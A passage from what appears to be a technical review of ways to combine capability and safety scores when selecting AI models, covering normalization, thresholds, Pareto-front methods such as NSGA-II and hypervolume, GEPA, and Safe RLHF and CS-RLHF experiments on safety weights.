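Scaling by the candidate pool has a stranger consequence. Suppose the search produces one more model, scoring 85 on capability and 10 on safety, perhaps because its safety training failed. A dominates it. If the extra model instead scores 20 on capability and 80 on safety because it refuses most requests, C dominates it. The table shows the min-max scores with equal weights.

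| Pool | A | B | C | Equivalent safety weight on raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| With (85, 10) added | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| With (20, 80) added | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Adding the unsafe model makes A win, and adding the incapable one makes C win. The unsafe model doubles the range of safety scores from 40 to 80 points, so each safety point counts half as much. A's safety score of 50, previously the worst in the pool, is now halfway up the scale. A very unsafe model therefore lowers the effective weight on safety, just as a very incapable one lowers the weight on capability. Normalizing with z-scores gives the same winners in both cases.

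In choice theory, *independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the principle that the order of two options should not depend on which other options are available. A weighted sum of raw scores satisfies this principle because each candidate's total depends only on its own results, but a weighted sum of scores normalized over the pool by min-max, z-score or rank does not.

Removing dominated candidates before scaling would fix both examples but not the general problem. A model that refuses everything might score 5 on capability and 91 on safety. No other candidate dominates it, because it is the safest, so it stays in the pool and the scaled scores become 0.81 for C and 0.50 for A.

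Basing the scale on the pool of candidates can make sense, because a developer working on a new task may not know whether 3 points is a large gain, and the spread of the candidates is evidence about that. But with min-max scaling, a single broken run can set one end of the scale even though it adds little to this evidence.

In an iterated search, the pool also changes from round to round. A parent's score from the second round cannot be compared with a child's from the fifth unless the program rescales both against the same pool. Paruolo and colleagues describe the same problem with z-scores in repeatedly published indices, where the mean and variance can change between editions.

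### COPA and scaling by rank

Javaloy and colleagues developed COPA to make different metrics comparable without a special formula for each. It replaces each result with the model's rank in the population of models, so that being in the top 10 percent means the same thing for accuracy as for energy use.

1. For each metric k, calculate uₖ, the share of models in the population that do strictly better. The best model gets 0 and the median model about 0.5.
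2. Combine the positions as (Σ |ωₖuₖ|^p)^(1/p), where the weights ωₖ add up to 1 and p is at least 1. Select the model with the lowest result.

The first step estimates the metric's cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a randomly drawn model does better than a given value. If the metric is continuous, the models' true positions on this function are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution. For n independent models, the estimate of a true position u has a variance of u(1 − u)/n, which is highest at the median. The standard error there is about 0.01 for 2,148 models but 0.125 for 16, the number of candidates in one round of Ma and colleagues' reward search. Candidates that descend from one another are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide for an iterated search.

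In the second step, p determines how much good results on one metric can offset bad results on another. With p = 1, the formula is a weighted average of positions. As p increases, the worst weighted position counts for more, and at p = ∞ only that position counts. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, being in the top 25 percent on the first metric counts the same as being in the top 75 percent on the second.

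Javaloy and colleagues applied COPA to 2,148 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results. They gave equal weight to average performance and the carbon dioxide emitted while running the tests, set p = ∞, and compared the result with those of three other methods.

| Method | Base of selected model | Average score | Models with a better score | Emissions | Models with lower emissions |
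|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled sum | Qwen2.5-32B | 43.5 | 0.9% | 3.53 kg | 87% |
| Simple additive weighting | GPT-2 | 6.0 | 91% | 0.04 kg | under 0.1% |
| Analytic hierarchy process | Falcon3-7B | 34.9 | 7% | 0.62 kg | 21% |
| COPA | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 17% | 0.60 kg | 18% |

The unscaled sum adds performance in points to emissions in kilograms, and performance dominates because its values span a much wider range. Simple additive weighting, in the version used here, divides each model's emissions by the lowest in the population. Because the lowest value is close to zero, nearly every other model gets a very high emissions ratio, and the method selects one of the weakest models. The analytic hierarchy process, which scores models through pairwise comparisons, makes a balanced choice, but it selects only a few different models as the weight changes, while COPA's choices spread along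 the whole front.

At equal weights, though, the Falcon model looks like the better choice. It scores 5.6 points higher than the model COPA selects and emits only about 19 grams (3 percent) more. COPA does not select Falcon because p = ∞ compares only the worse of each model's two positions, which is 21 percent for Falcon and 18 percent for the selected model. Averaging the positions would have favoured Falcon, by 14 percent to 18. Ranking also makes the small difference in emissions look larger, because many models have similar emissions.

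Among 240 image classifiers with different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, COPA again selected models spread along the Pareto front, but min-max scaling and the analytic hierarchy process also did well. The choice of scaling mattered less for these classifiers than on the leaderboard.

Javaloy and colleagues also re-ranked DecodingTrust, a benchmark that scores language models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. The official ranking uses a plain average. Averaging ranks instead moved the Vicuna and MPT models up by around ten places and two GPT models down by almost as many. Claude and Gemini Pro 1.0 still took the top two places for almost every value of p. Both were in the top ten on nearly every aspect, and a model that does well on almost every aspect comes first under most scalings.

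Ranks discard the size of differences, which is their main drawback. Three models with attack success rates of 1, 2 and 40 percent get evenly spaced ranks if no other model falls between them. Javaloy and colleagues accept this limitation and advise users to check the original values before deciding.

Ranks still depend on the pool. The number of failed runs matters, but not how badly each one fails, since a safety score of 10 affects the ranks of A, B, C and D exactly as a score of 49 would. Averaging ranks selects B from the original four candidates. Adding the broken run at (85, 10) brings A level with B, and adding a near-copy at (84, 9) puts A ahead. A search that makes many variations on one parent can therefore change its own scale. Rejected models can also have an effect, as when Javaloy and colleagues excluded classifiers that failed a fairness limit but still used them to calculate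 the positions of the rest.

### Scaling against fixed points

A developer can avoid this dependence by choosing a floor and a target for each metric before the search starts, and scoring candidates as

(x − floor) / (target − floor).

The formula looks like min-max scaling, but no later candidate can change its constants. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* lists distance to a target among its methods and gives the Kyoto Protocol's goal for cutting emissions as an example. Some automated searches similarly report what share of the gap between a baseline and a reference result each candidate closes. Dividing by a gap also avoids the problem with baselines near zero, as long as the gap isn't tiny.

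Even when the endpoints of each scale are fixed, where they are set can decide which candidate wins. If capability is scaled from 50 to 100 and safety from 40 to 100, C beats A by 0.52 to 0.48 with equal weights. If the safety scale starts at 0 instead, A beats C by 0.65 to 0.55. Whoever sets the floor therefore has to justify it, just as they would a weight. The advantage of a fixed floor is that they can justify it before they know which candidate it favours, and a failed run cannot move it.

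Choosing sensible limits for a new test can be hard, and old limits may stop being useful as models improve. If most candidates pass the target, the developer has to decide whether further gains should still count. Changing the limits midway through a search changes how much of a gain on one metric makes up for a loss on another, so the developer has to rescore earlier candidates before comparing them with later ones.

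A program could also rank candidates against a fixed reference group, such as 200 existing models, rather than against one another. New failures and near-copies would then not affect other candidates' ranks. But once the search finds candidates that beat the whole reference group on a metric, they all get the same rank on it, no matter how much they differ.

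## Pareto selection, thresholds and non-linear scores

A weighted sum never selects B, the compromise among the four made-up candidates, but several other common rules do. The table applies five of them to A (90 on capability, 50 on safety), B (75, 66), C (60, 90) and D (70, 60).

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: require safety of at least 65, then take the highest capability | fails | 75 | 60 | fails | B |
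| Lexicographic: take the highest safety, use capability only to break ties | 50 | 66 | 90 | 60 | C |
| Max-min: take the highest score on the worse metric | 50 | 66 | 60 | 60 | B |
| Tchebycheff: take the smallest value of the larger shortfall from (90, 90) | 40 | 24 | 30 | 30 | B |
| Geometric mean: take the highest square root of capability × safety | 67.1 | 70.4 | 73.5 | 64.8 | C |

Each rule involves a choice that can change the winner, such as where to put the threshold or which metric comes first.

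### Thresholds

A safety gate selects B at any threshold above 50 and up to 66. Lower thresholds select A, higher ones up to 90 select C, and above 90 no candidate passes. De Weer and colleagues give the general theorem that every point on a front can be selected with some threshold, even if the front has dents. Setting the threshold to the point's own score is enough. They note that some thresholds are impossible to meet, which is a serious drawback.

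In a search, this is most likely in the early rounds. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, a guide to the program-search system AlphaEvolve, suggests returning a large negative score when a program breaks a limit. But if every failure gets the same score, the search cannot distinguish a near miss from a program that misses by a wide margin. One solution is to rank failures by how far they miss and place them all below the candidates that pass.

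A threshold also gives no credit for safety above the line. At a threshold of 65, a model with 76 on capability and 65 on safety beats one with 75 and 89. Over many rounds, this favours candidates that give up spare safety for capability, so the survivors tend to gather just above the line, where measurement error matters most. On a safety test with 1,000 prompts, a model whose true score is 64 would have about a one in four chance of scoring 65 or higher. If the search produces ten such models, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one passes. Retesting on new prompts would catch about three quarters of those that passed by luck.

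A developer can rank the candidates that pass the safety threshold by a weighted sum, so that safety above the threshold still counts. With a threshold of 65 and equal weights, C beats B by 75 to 70.5. The weighted sum can still miss compromises among the remaining candidates, as it can without a threshold.

### Thresholds compared with penalty weights

In training, developers often replace a limit on an unwanted quantity with a penalty, which adds that quantity to the training objective with a fixed weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this is often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements.

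Their first reason is the problem of dents, which they illustrate by minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε, which uses the whole allowance. Replacing the limit with a penalty, and minimizing cos x + c sin x, doesn't produce this answer for any weight c. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and meets the limit, but cos x has its worst possible value. At c = 1 the two ends tie.

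They also argue that a penalty weight sets how much a metric counts in the score, while the requirement is a level the metric must reach, so developers have to find the right weight by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that aimed to remove at least half of a neural network's parameters. It took seven full training runs to find a weight that met the target without removing far too many.

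Their last reason is accountability. Lowering a threshold from 65 to 60 visibly relaxes a requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect but look like routine tuning. A language model meant to give no unsafe answers may then give a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, even though nobody stated that trade-off. They recommend methods that target the limit directly, such as Lagrangian training, which adjusts the penalty weight during training.

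The argument has caveats, several of which Ramirez and colleagues state. If the problem is convex and the developer knows the right weight, the penalty gives the same solution as the limit. Penalties may suit qualities that a developer is willing to trade off. A model may meet the limit on its training data but break it on new data.

Tuning is less of a burden when choosing from a fixed list of finished candidates, because trying a new weight or threshold requires no training.

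### Lexicographic order

A lexicographic rule ranks the metrics by importance and uses each one only to break ties on those before it. Ranking safety first selects C, and ranking capability first selects A. If a model with 90.1 on safety and 5 on capability were added, the safety-first rule would select it, even though it is almost useless.

Exact ties are rare when metrics are noisy, so the second metric hardly ever matters. Treating small differences as ties makes it matter more often, but can produce a cycle in the ranking. Suppose safety scores within 2 points of each other count as equal, and three models score as follows.

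| Model | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 60 |
| Y | 88.5 | 70 |
| Z | 87 | 80 |

Y beats X because they tie on safety and Y is more capable. Z beats Y for the same reason, but X beats Z because it is 3 points safer. The winner of a series of pairwise comparisons therefore depends on their order. Comparing each candidate's safety score with the best one avoids this cycle. Only X and Y are within 2 points of the best score, and Y wins because it is more capable.

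### Judging candidates by their worst metric

Max-min gives B a score of 66, its safety score, and C a score of 60, its capability score. A high score on one metric cannot make up for a low score on the other, but the rule ignores everything except the worst metric. A model with 67 on both would beat B, despite scoring only 1 point higher on safety and 8 points lower on capability. A model with 66 on both would tie with B even though B dominates it, so the search needs a second rule for ties.

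Max-min selection also relies on 66 on a safety test meaning the same as 66 on a capability test. If the developer switched to a harder capability test on which every candidate scored 40 points lower, capability would be the lower score for B, C and D, and A would win with 50 on both.

The Tchebycheff rule scores each candidate by its largest shortfall from an ideal point, and lower scores are better. Taking the best score on each metric as the ideal gives (90, 90). B falls short by 15 on capability and 24 on safety, so its score is 24. Here the rule gives the same ranking as max-min because the ideal is 90 for both metrics. If the developer instead sets the safety ideal at 100, a perfect score, B's largest shortfall rises to 34 while C's stays at 30, so C wins.

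Each shortfall can also be multiplied by a weight. With w on safety and 1 − w on capability, and (90, 90) as the ideal, B wins for any w between about 0.27 and 0.56. A wins below that range and C above it. Unlike the weighted sum, this score selects the intermediate option, B, when the weights are moderate.

The rule is equivalent to requiring 90 on both metrics, then lowering both requirements at the same rate until a candidate meets them. B is the first to do so, at 66. A more general rule, named after Pascoletti and Serafini, lets the developer choose the starting point and how fast each requirement falls. Holding the safety requirement fixed and lowering only the capability requirement gives an ordinary safety threshold. De Weer and colleagues note that when both requirements fall, even a badly chosen starting point leads to a solution that no other beats on every metric, and that varying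 the starting point can reach the whole Pareto front.

A score based on the largest shortfall switches abruptly from one metric to another, which makes it awkward for gradient-based training. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a smoothed version to train agents on resource-allocation problems with non-convex Pareto fronts.

### Multiplying scores

The geometric mean lets a gain in one metric offset a loss in the other, but the lower a metric falls, the larger the gain needed to offset a further loss. Because the mean multiplies the metrics, a 10 percent rise in safety raises the score as much as a 10 percent rise in capability. One extra point of safety therefore counts as much as about 1.8 points of capability for A, which has low safety, and about 0.67 points for C.

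With equal weights, the geometric mean selects C, as the plain average does. Unlike a weighted sum, it can select B, but only if the weight on safety is between about 0.396 and 0.418. A compromise can therefore be hard to select even with a non-linear score.

Multiplying one metric by a constant does not affect the ranking, because every score changes by the same factor, but subtracting a constant does. If random guessing scores 50 on the capability test and the developer subtracts 50 from every result, A wins with 44.7, ahead of B with 40.6 and C with 30.

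When metrics are multiplied, a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero. A developer may want this for a model that resists no attacks, but it also lets one broken test erase all other information about a candidate. *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that produce video series, raises any component below 0.05 to 0.05 before multiplying, so improvements below that floor don't change the score. Its total is completeness × quality^(3/4) × process^(1/4), with each component between 0 and 1, so it can never exceed completeness. If safety took the place of completeness in this formula, a model's total could not exceed its safety score, however capable the model was.

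### Keeping the whole front

A search can also keep many candidates from the front and continue from all of them. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) describes the best-known method, NSGA-II, which is designed for searches that keep a fixed number of candidates, N. Each round has four steps.

1. Produce N new candidates and pool them with the N parents.
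2. Sort the pool into layers. The first is the Pareto front, the second is the front of the candidates that remain without the first, and so on.
3. Keep whole layers, starting with the first, until the next one does not fit.
4. Fill the remaining places from that layer with the candidates that have the most space around them.

Among the four example candidates, A, B and C form the first layer and D the second. If the search has room for three, it drops D. If it has room for two, the result depends on the *crowding distance* in step 4. For each metric, the search sorts the candidates and measures the gap between each candidate's two neighbours as a share of the metric's range, then adds these gaps across metrics. The candidates at the ends get an infinite distance, so the search always prefers them. B's distance is only 30/30 + 40/40 = 2, so the search keeps A and C. Preserving diversity therefore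 removes B, the compromise candidate, when space is short. The method needs no weights, but the candidates set the range of each metric, so an extreme candidate on the front can change which candidates survive.

The crowding distance works much less well with three or more metrics. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, studied a simple problem in which every solution is on the front and the task is only to cover it. They proved that the time NSGA-II needs becomes exponential once there are at least three metrics, even with large populations. One of their examples has four metrics and these five solutions:

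| Metric | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Solution 3 | Solution 4 | Solution 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Second | 101 | 99 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 99 | 101 | 100 |
| Fourth | 200 | 200 | 101 | 99 | 100 |

Solution 5 is far from the others, so a diversity rule should keep it. But on each metric alone, it has one neighbour 1 point above and another 1 point below. Its crowding distance is 8/101, or about 0.08, the lowest of the five, so NSGA-II would drop it first. This cannot happen with two metrics, because sorting a front by one metric also sorts it by the other, in reverse. Zheng and Doerr mention a later analysis showing that NSGA-III, which replaces the crowding distance with a set of reference points, avoids this problem. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) presents a fix that changes the distance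 measure.

### Hypervolume

*Hypervolume* gives a whole set of candidates one number. With two metrics, draw a rectangle from a chosen reference point to each candidate and measure the total area they cover, counting overlaps once. With a reference point of (0, 0), the calculation for A, B and C is:

- A covers 90 × 50 = 4,500.
- B adds the part above A's rectangle, 75 × (66 − 50) = 1,200.
- C adds the part above B's, 60 × (90 − 66) = 1,440.

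The total is 7,140. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's. According to *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020), the measure's main attraction is that a set that dominates another always has a larger hypervolume.

When space is short, a search can drop the candidate whose removal loses the least area. The reference point affects which candidate that is. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common way to set it, which is to take the front's lowest score on each metric and subtract a tenth of the front's range on that metric. For A, B and C, that gives (57, 46).

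| Reference point | Area lost without A | Area lost without B | Area lost without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 750 | 240 | 1,440 |
| (57, 46) | 60 | 240 | 72 |

With the first reference point, the search drops B. With the second, B has the largest area of the three, and the search drops A first. B's area stays the same because its neighbours enclose it, while the areas of the two end points extend to the reference point. A reference point with a safety score of 50 or more would give A no area, which has much the same effect as a safety gate.

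The reference point can also reverse comparisons between whole sets. In an example from *Dominance Move* (2017), one set has a hypervolume of 44 and another has 40, but with a different reference point the first has 48 and the second has 49. Guerreiro and colleagues note that changing a metric's units does not change the order of the sets, as long as the reference point is rescaled too. Multiplying a metric by 100, for example, multiplies every hypervolume by 100. However, hypervolumes on different scales are not comparable, and a non-linear scale such as ranks can change the order.

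Jiang and colleagues point out that an unreliable agent, one that finds excellent solutions only some of the time, can still achieve a high hypervolume. They therefore also report the share of its solutions that no other solution dominates.

Hypervolume can help decide which candidate to train next. The *hypervolume improvement* of a new candidate is the area it would add to the current set. Its scores are unknown before training, but a statistical model fitted to earlier results can predict how likely different outcomes are. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) defines *expected hypervolume improvement* as the average improvement over those outcomes, weighted by their predicted probability.

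Suppose an untested recipe is equally likely to produce a model at (80, 70) or at (70, 60), and the reference point is (0, 0). The first outcome would raise the area from 7,140 to 7,300, and the second would add nothing because B dominates it, so the expected improvement is 80. A recipe certain to produce (77, 67) would add only 49. The method therefore selects the uncertain recipe, since a bad outcome wastes a training run but does not shrink the front.

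*Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) notes that the standard version of expected hypervolume improvement assumes measurements without noise, and develops a version for noisy metrics. With noise, a candidate can join the Pareto front through luck, and better candidates found later can then look like no improvement.

*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) shows that noise can matter a lot even when a search keeps a Pareto front. The system used a language model to improve programs that rank hotel search results by relevance, bookings and revenue. It kept the best trade-offs among the three and used a single score only to break ties. When the model could change only the training objective, scores rose steadily during the search, but on new data the final selections gained just 0.0004 to 0.0014 on a relevance measure that runs from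 0 to 1. The uncertainty in the search's measurements was ±0.007 to ±0.009. Increasing the number of validation queries from 1,600 to 6,000 halved the noise and tripled the gain on new data.

In a second experiment, the model could rewrite the whole pipeline, including the input features. The possible improvements were now larger than the noise, and about 70 percent of the gains survived. The best of three runs beat a tuned baseline on all three metrics, although its revenue gain was within the noise. Both experiments kept a Pareto front, so the front alone does not explain why their results differed.

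### Too many metrics

Dominance becomes less useful as the number of metrics grows. If two candidates' scores are independent on m metrics and never tie, the chance that one dominates the other is 1/2^(m − 1). That is one in two for two metrics, one in 16 for five and one in 512 for ten. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on randomly generated test problems. Fewer than 5 percent of all solutions were on the Pareto front with two metrics, about half with seven and more than 99 percent with 20.

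In small groups, such as the 16 reward functions in each of Ma and colleagues' rounds, almost every candidate becomes undominated with fewer metrics. In random groups of ten, Allmendinger and colleagues found that about 30 percent of candidates were undominated with two metrics and over 90 percent with six or more. When almost every candidate is on the front, sorting by dominance hardly distinguishes between them. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) describes how some algorithms, in the limit, repeatedly select at random from the current front. Positive correlations between metrics make dominance more common, so ten tests of closely related skills leave fewer candidates undominated than ten unrelated tests.

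Google Cloud's guide to AlphaEvolve advises using no more than three to five metrics. With too many, almost every program is best at something, and the system spends most of its time evolving programs that do well on trivial or noisy metrics. The guide recommends reducing the number by selecting metrics, aggregating them or using a statistical method that replaces correlated metrics with a few combined ones. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve with two metrics to find programs that trade off predicting behaviour well against being easy to interpret.

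Separate scores can also lead to overfitting. In one case in the guide, passing five benchmark scores separately produced programs that overfitted to some of the benchmarks, while passing only the sum produced programs that generalized better to unseen ones. The guide gives no measurements for this case, so the size of the effect is unclear. According to the guide, combined scores are also easier to reason about and debug.

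Aggregating metrics also brings back the problems of weights and scales. A developer who averages eight capability tests into one metric and four safety tests into another gets a manageable two-metric front. But a model that resists simple requests well and sophisticated attacks badly can still have a good average safety score, and the developer won't see this weakness when choosing from the front.

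### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) directly compares front-based selection with always keeping the best candidate. In GEPA, a language model improves an AI system's prompts by reading records of what went right and wrong, while the system's own model stays fixed. GEPA chooses which prompt to improve next as follows.

1. For each example in a validation set, find the prompts with the highest score on that example.
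2. From these prompts, remove any that another dominates across the examples.
3. Draw a parent at random, with a probability proportional to the number of examples on which it is best.

Agrawal and colleagues compared this with always improving the prompt with the highest average score, and with beam search, which keeps the top four. They left the rest of the system unchanged and used Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on four tasks.

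| Parent selection | HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | IFBench (following instructions) | HoVer (checking claims) | PUPA (protecting privacy) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | – |
| Best average only | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 6.05 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 5.11 |
| Front over examples | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 12.44 |

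Selecting from the Pareto front doubled the average gain and gave the best result on every task. In one search that Agrawal and colleagues plot, always improving the best prompt produced one better strategy early, but the rest of the search budget went to failed attempts to refine it.

This result supports keeping varied parents, but it does not test how to combine safety and capability. GEPA builds its Pareto front from scores on individual examples of one task, and it still chooses the prompt with the highest average score at the end. The examples far outnumber the three to five metrics that Google Cloud recommends. GEPA may avoid the many-metrics problem because its examples all test the same task, and because prompts that are best on more examples become parents more often.

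*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) shows this mechanism in a run on mathematics problems. A prompt that scored 0.912 did better on some problems than the leader, which scored 0.9185, so it stayed available as a parent. It came last and had no descendants, so keeping it made no difference to the result. The study also warns that one run does not show how stable GEPA's results are.

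*Beneath the Surface* (2026) compares GEPA with other methods for improving AI agents and concludes that different processes can produce similar final gains. One of these methods, A-Evolve, filters candidates at a different stage than GEPA and uses different evidence.

### Choosing one candidate from the front

If a search keeps A, B and C, someone still has to choose which one to release, but they can see what they would give up with each option. This helps most when nobody knew beforehand what trade-offs were possible.

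An unattended search needs a programmed rule for choosing the final model. A developer could choose parents from the Pareto front and use a safety threshold to choose the final model. This would keep B's descendants available without basing the final choice on an average. But if NSGA-II had room for only two candidates and dropped B, nobody could select B later.

Developers also don't need to map the whole front if they already know the safety threshold a model must meet. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) treats finding the front and finding the best prompt that satisfies a constraint as separate problems. To find the best prompt under a constraint, a search can focus its tests on candidates near the safety threshold and on the most capable ones that pass it, and ignore the rest of the front.

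## Experiments that vary the weight on safety in training from human feedback

Researchers have trained the same starting model with different safety weights, or with different ways of adding rewards, and compared the results. Most used small models, and many relied on reward models or chatbots as judges. Their experiments vary the training reward, not the score used to select among finished models.

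### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, kept helpfulness and safety separate for as long as possible. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful answers to 53 percent of their test prompts. Crowdworkers ranked its answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The team then trained a reward model R, which gives helpful answers high scores, and a cost model C, which gives harmful answers high scores. Rankings show only which of two answers is more harmful, so the team used the safety labels to set a zero point for C, above which an answer counts as unsafe.

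The simplest way to combine reward R and cost C is R − νC, with a fixed weight ν. Safe RLHF instead maximizes the average reward while requiring that J, the average cost plus a margin d, stay at or below zero. It adjusts λ, the weight on cost, during training.

1. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and R and C score the answers.
2. The program updates a moving average of the cost and uses it to estimate J.
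3. It sets ln λ(new) = ln λ + αλJ, where α is a small learning rate. The weight rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while the model meets it.
4. It trains the language model on (R − λC)/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large weight from making the training steps larger.

In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. One update raised λ to about 1.05 if the average cost was 5 above the limit, or lowered it to about 0.95 if the average cost was 5 below. After three rounds, 2.45 percent of answers were harmful, and human judges found the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B. We can't attribute these results to the adaptive weight alone, because the team also collected new attack prompts before the second and third rounds.

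To test the weight separately, Dai and colleagues trained models with the safety weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and asked GPT-4 to compare their answers with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 produced more balanced models, but they still improved less than the Safe RLHF model. The experiment is good evidence that the weight matters, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would match the adaptive method, because the team tried nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5.

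Dai and colleagues also tried asking crowdworkers for one overall preference, which leaves the weighting to each worker. The workers agreed with one another 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for helpfulness and 66.5 percent for safety. The model trained on these overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less.

### Why one fixed weight should be enough in theory

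*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors to this method. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the model meets the limit, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

Their own analysis bears directly on the seven-weight experiment. They consider a model that should earn the highest average reward r while keeping the average cost c at or below a limit τ, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference model. If some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the limit, a single fixed weight λ* solves the problem. For any weight λ, the best policy gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

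π_ref(y | x) × exp((r − λc)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability. As in other idealized reinforcement learning, dents in the front are no obstacle here. The drift penalty also prevents ties, since each weight has exactly one best policy. Raising λ never raises that policy's average cost, so a binary search can find λ*.

Chittepu and colleagues tested this without retraining by using *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model writes several responses and a program returns the one with the highest r − λc. For one model with 3 billion parameters, the calculated λ* was 0.6. Lower weights led to responses that exceeded the limit, and higher weights reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

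If this theory described real training exactly, a fine enough grid of fixed weights would have matched Safe RLHF. But real training stops early and takes noisy steps, so a weight that changes during training could still help. A model trained with Safe RLHF had the best trade-off in Chittepu and colleagues' comparison. That comparison included other training methods and selecting responses from an untrained model's output, but not training at a well-chosen fixed weight.

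Their results also depended on the judge. Scores from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models changed clearly as λ rose from 0 to 0.6 to 2.0, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-N responses hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was largely rating overall quality in both cases. The specialized models may instead have been sensitive to differences that otherwise matter little, since the models used to pick the responses were trained on data similar to theirs.

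### A fixed penalty above a threshold

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for returning to a fixed weight but changing the shape of the penalty. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0),

where d is now the limit itself. A model below the limit pays nothing, and a model above it pays λ for each unit of excess.

A large enough λ keeps the best policy from exceeding the limit by much. Suppose that every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. Pandit and colleagues' theorem is that if λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that meets it. The reason is that the penalty for a larger excess would be more than R_max, the most reward a policy could earn. This argument assumes that the best policy that meets the limit has an average reward of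 at least zero. If that average could be as low as −R_max, the same argument would need a λ twice as large.

Pandit and colleagues compared a safety weight that varied between 3 and 10 during training with one fixed at 30. With the varying weight, nearly half of the unsafe responses to *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise harmful requests, crossed the threshold into the safe region, but many did not. With the weight fixed at 30, every response was in the safe region, but many became much less helpful, including some that would have been safe anyway. The researchers attribute the varying weight's weaker result partly to the instability of changing the weight during training. However, 30 is three to ten times as large as the other weights, and a run with the weight fixed at 5 would be needed to separate the two explanations.

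In training, CS-RLHF applies its penalty to the average cost of a batch, so the penalty can harm safe answers even though it stops at the limit. Whenever the average is too high, the update pushes down the cost of all responses in the batch, and with a penalty weight of 30 it pushes hard. The average can also hide a harmful answer. With a limit of 0.5, two answers with costs of 0.9 and 0.05 average 0.475 and incur no penalty.

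CS-RLHF also replaces the cost model with a classifier that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. To separate the effect of this change from that of the new penalty, Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each combination of cost model or classifier and old or new penalty, then asked people to judge the responses.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
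| Safe RLHF | Adaptive λ | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, above threshold | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive λ | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed, above threshold | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the penalty added 6.3 points of safety with the old cost model and 18.3 with the new one. The adaptive method may have been at a disadvantage in the third row because the classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0.5, the excess can never be more than 0.5, so if the team kept the learning rate of 0.01 from Safe RLHF's first round, a λ of 1 would rise by at most 0.5 percent per update.

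Pandit and colleagues also used their formula for best-of-N sampling, this time applying the penalty to each response separately. For each of 80 prompts, models trained with the two methods each wrote ten responses, and an expert judged the one with the highest score. For CS-RLHF, 76 of the selected responses were safe and 73 were both safe and helpful. For Safe RLHF, 49 were safe and 44 were both. These results show that the CS-RLHF model produced better responses to choose from. Because the team did not apply both formulas to the same responses, we can't tell whether the thresholded formula is better than R − νC at selecting them.

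### Why the two studies disagree

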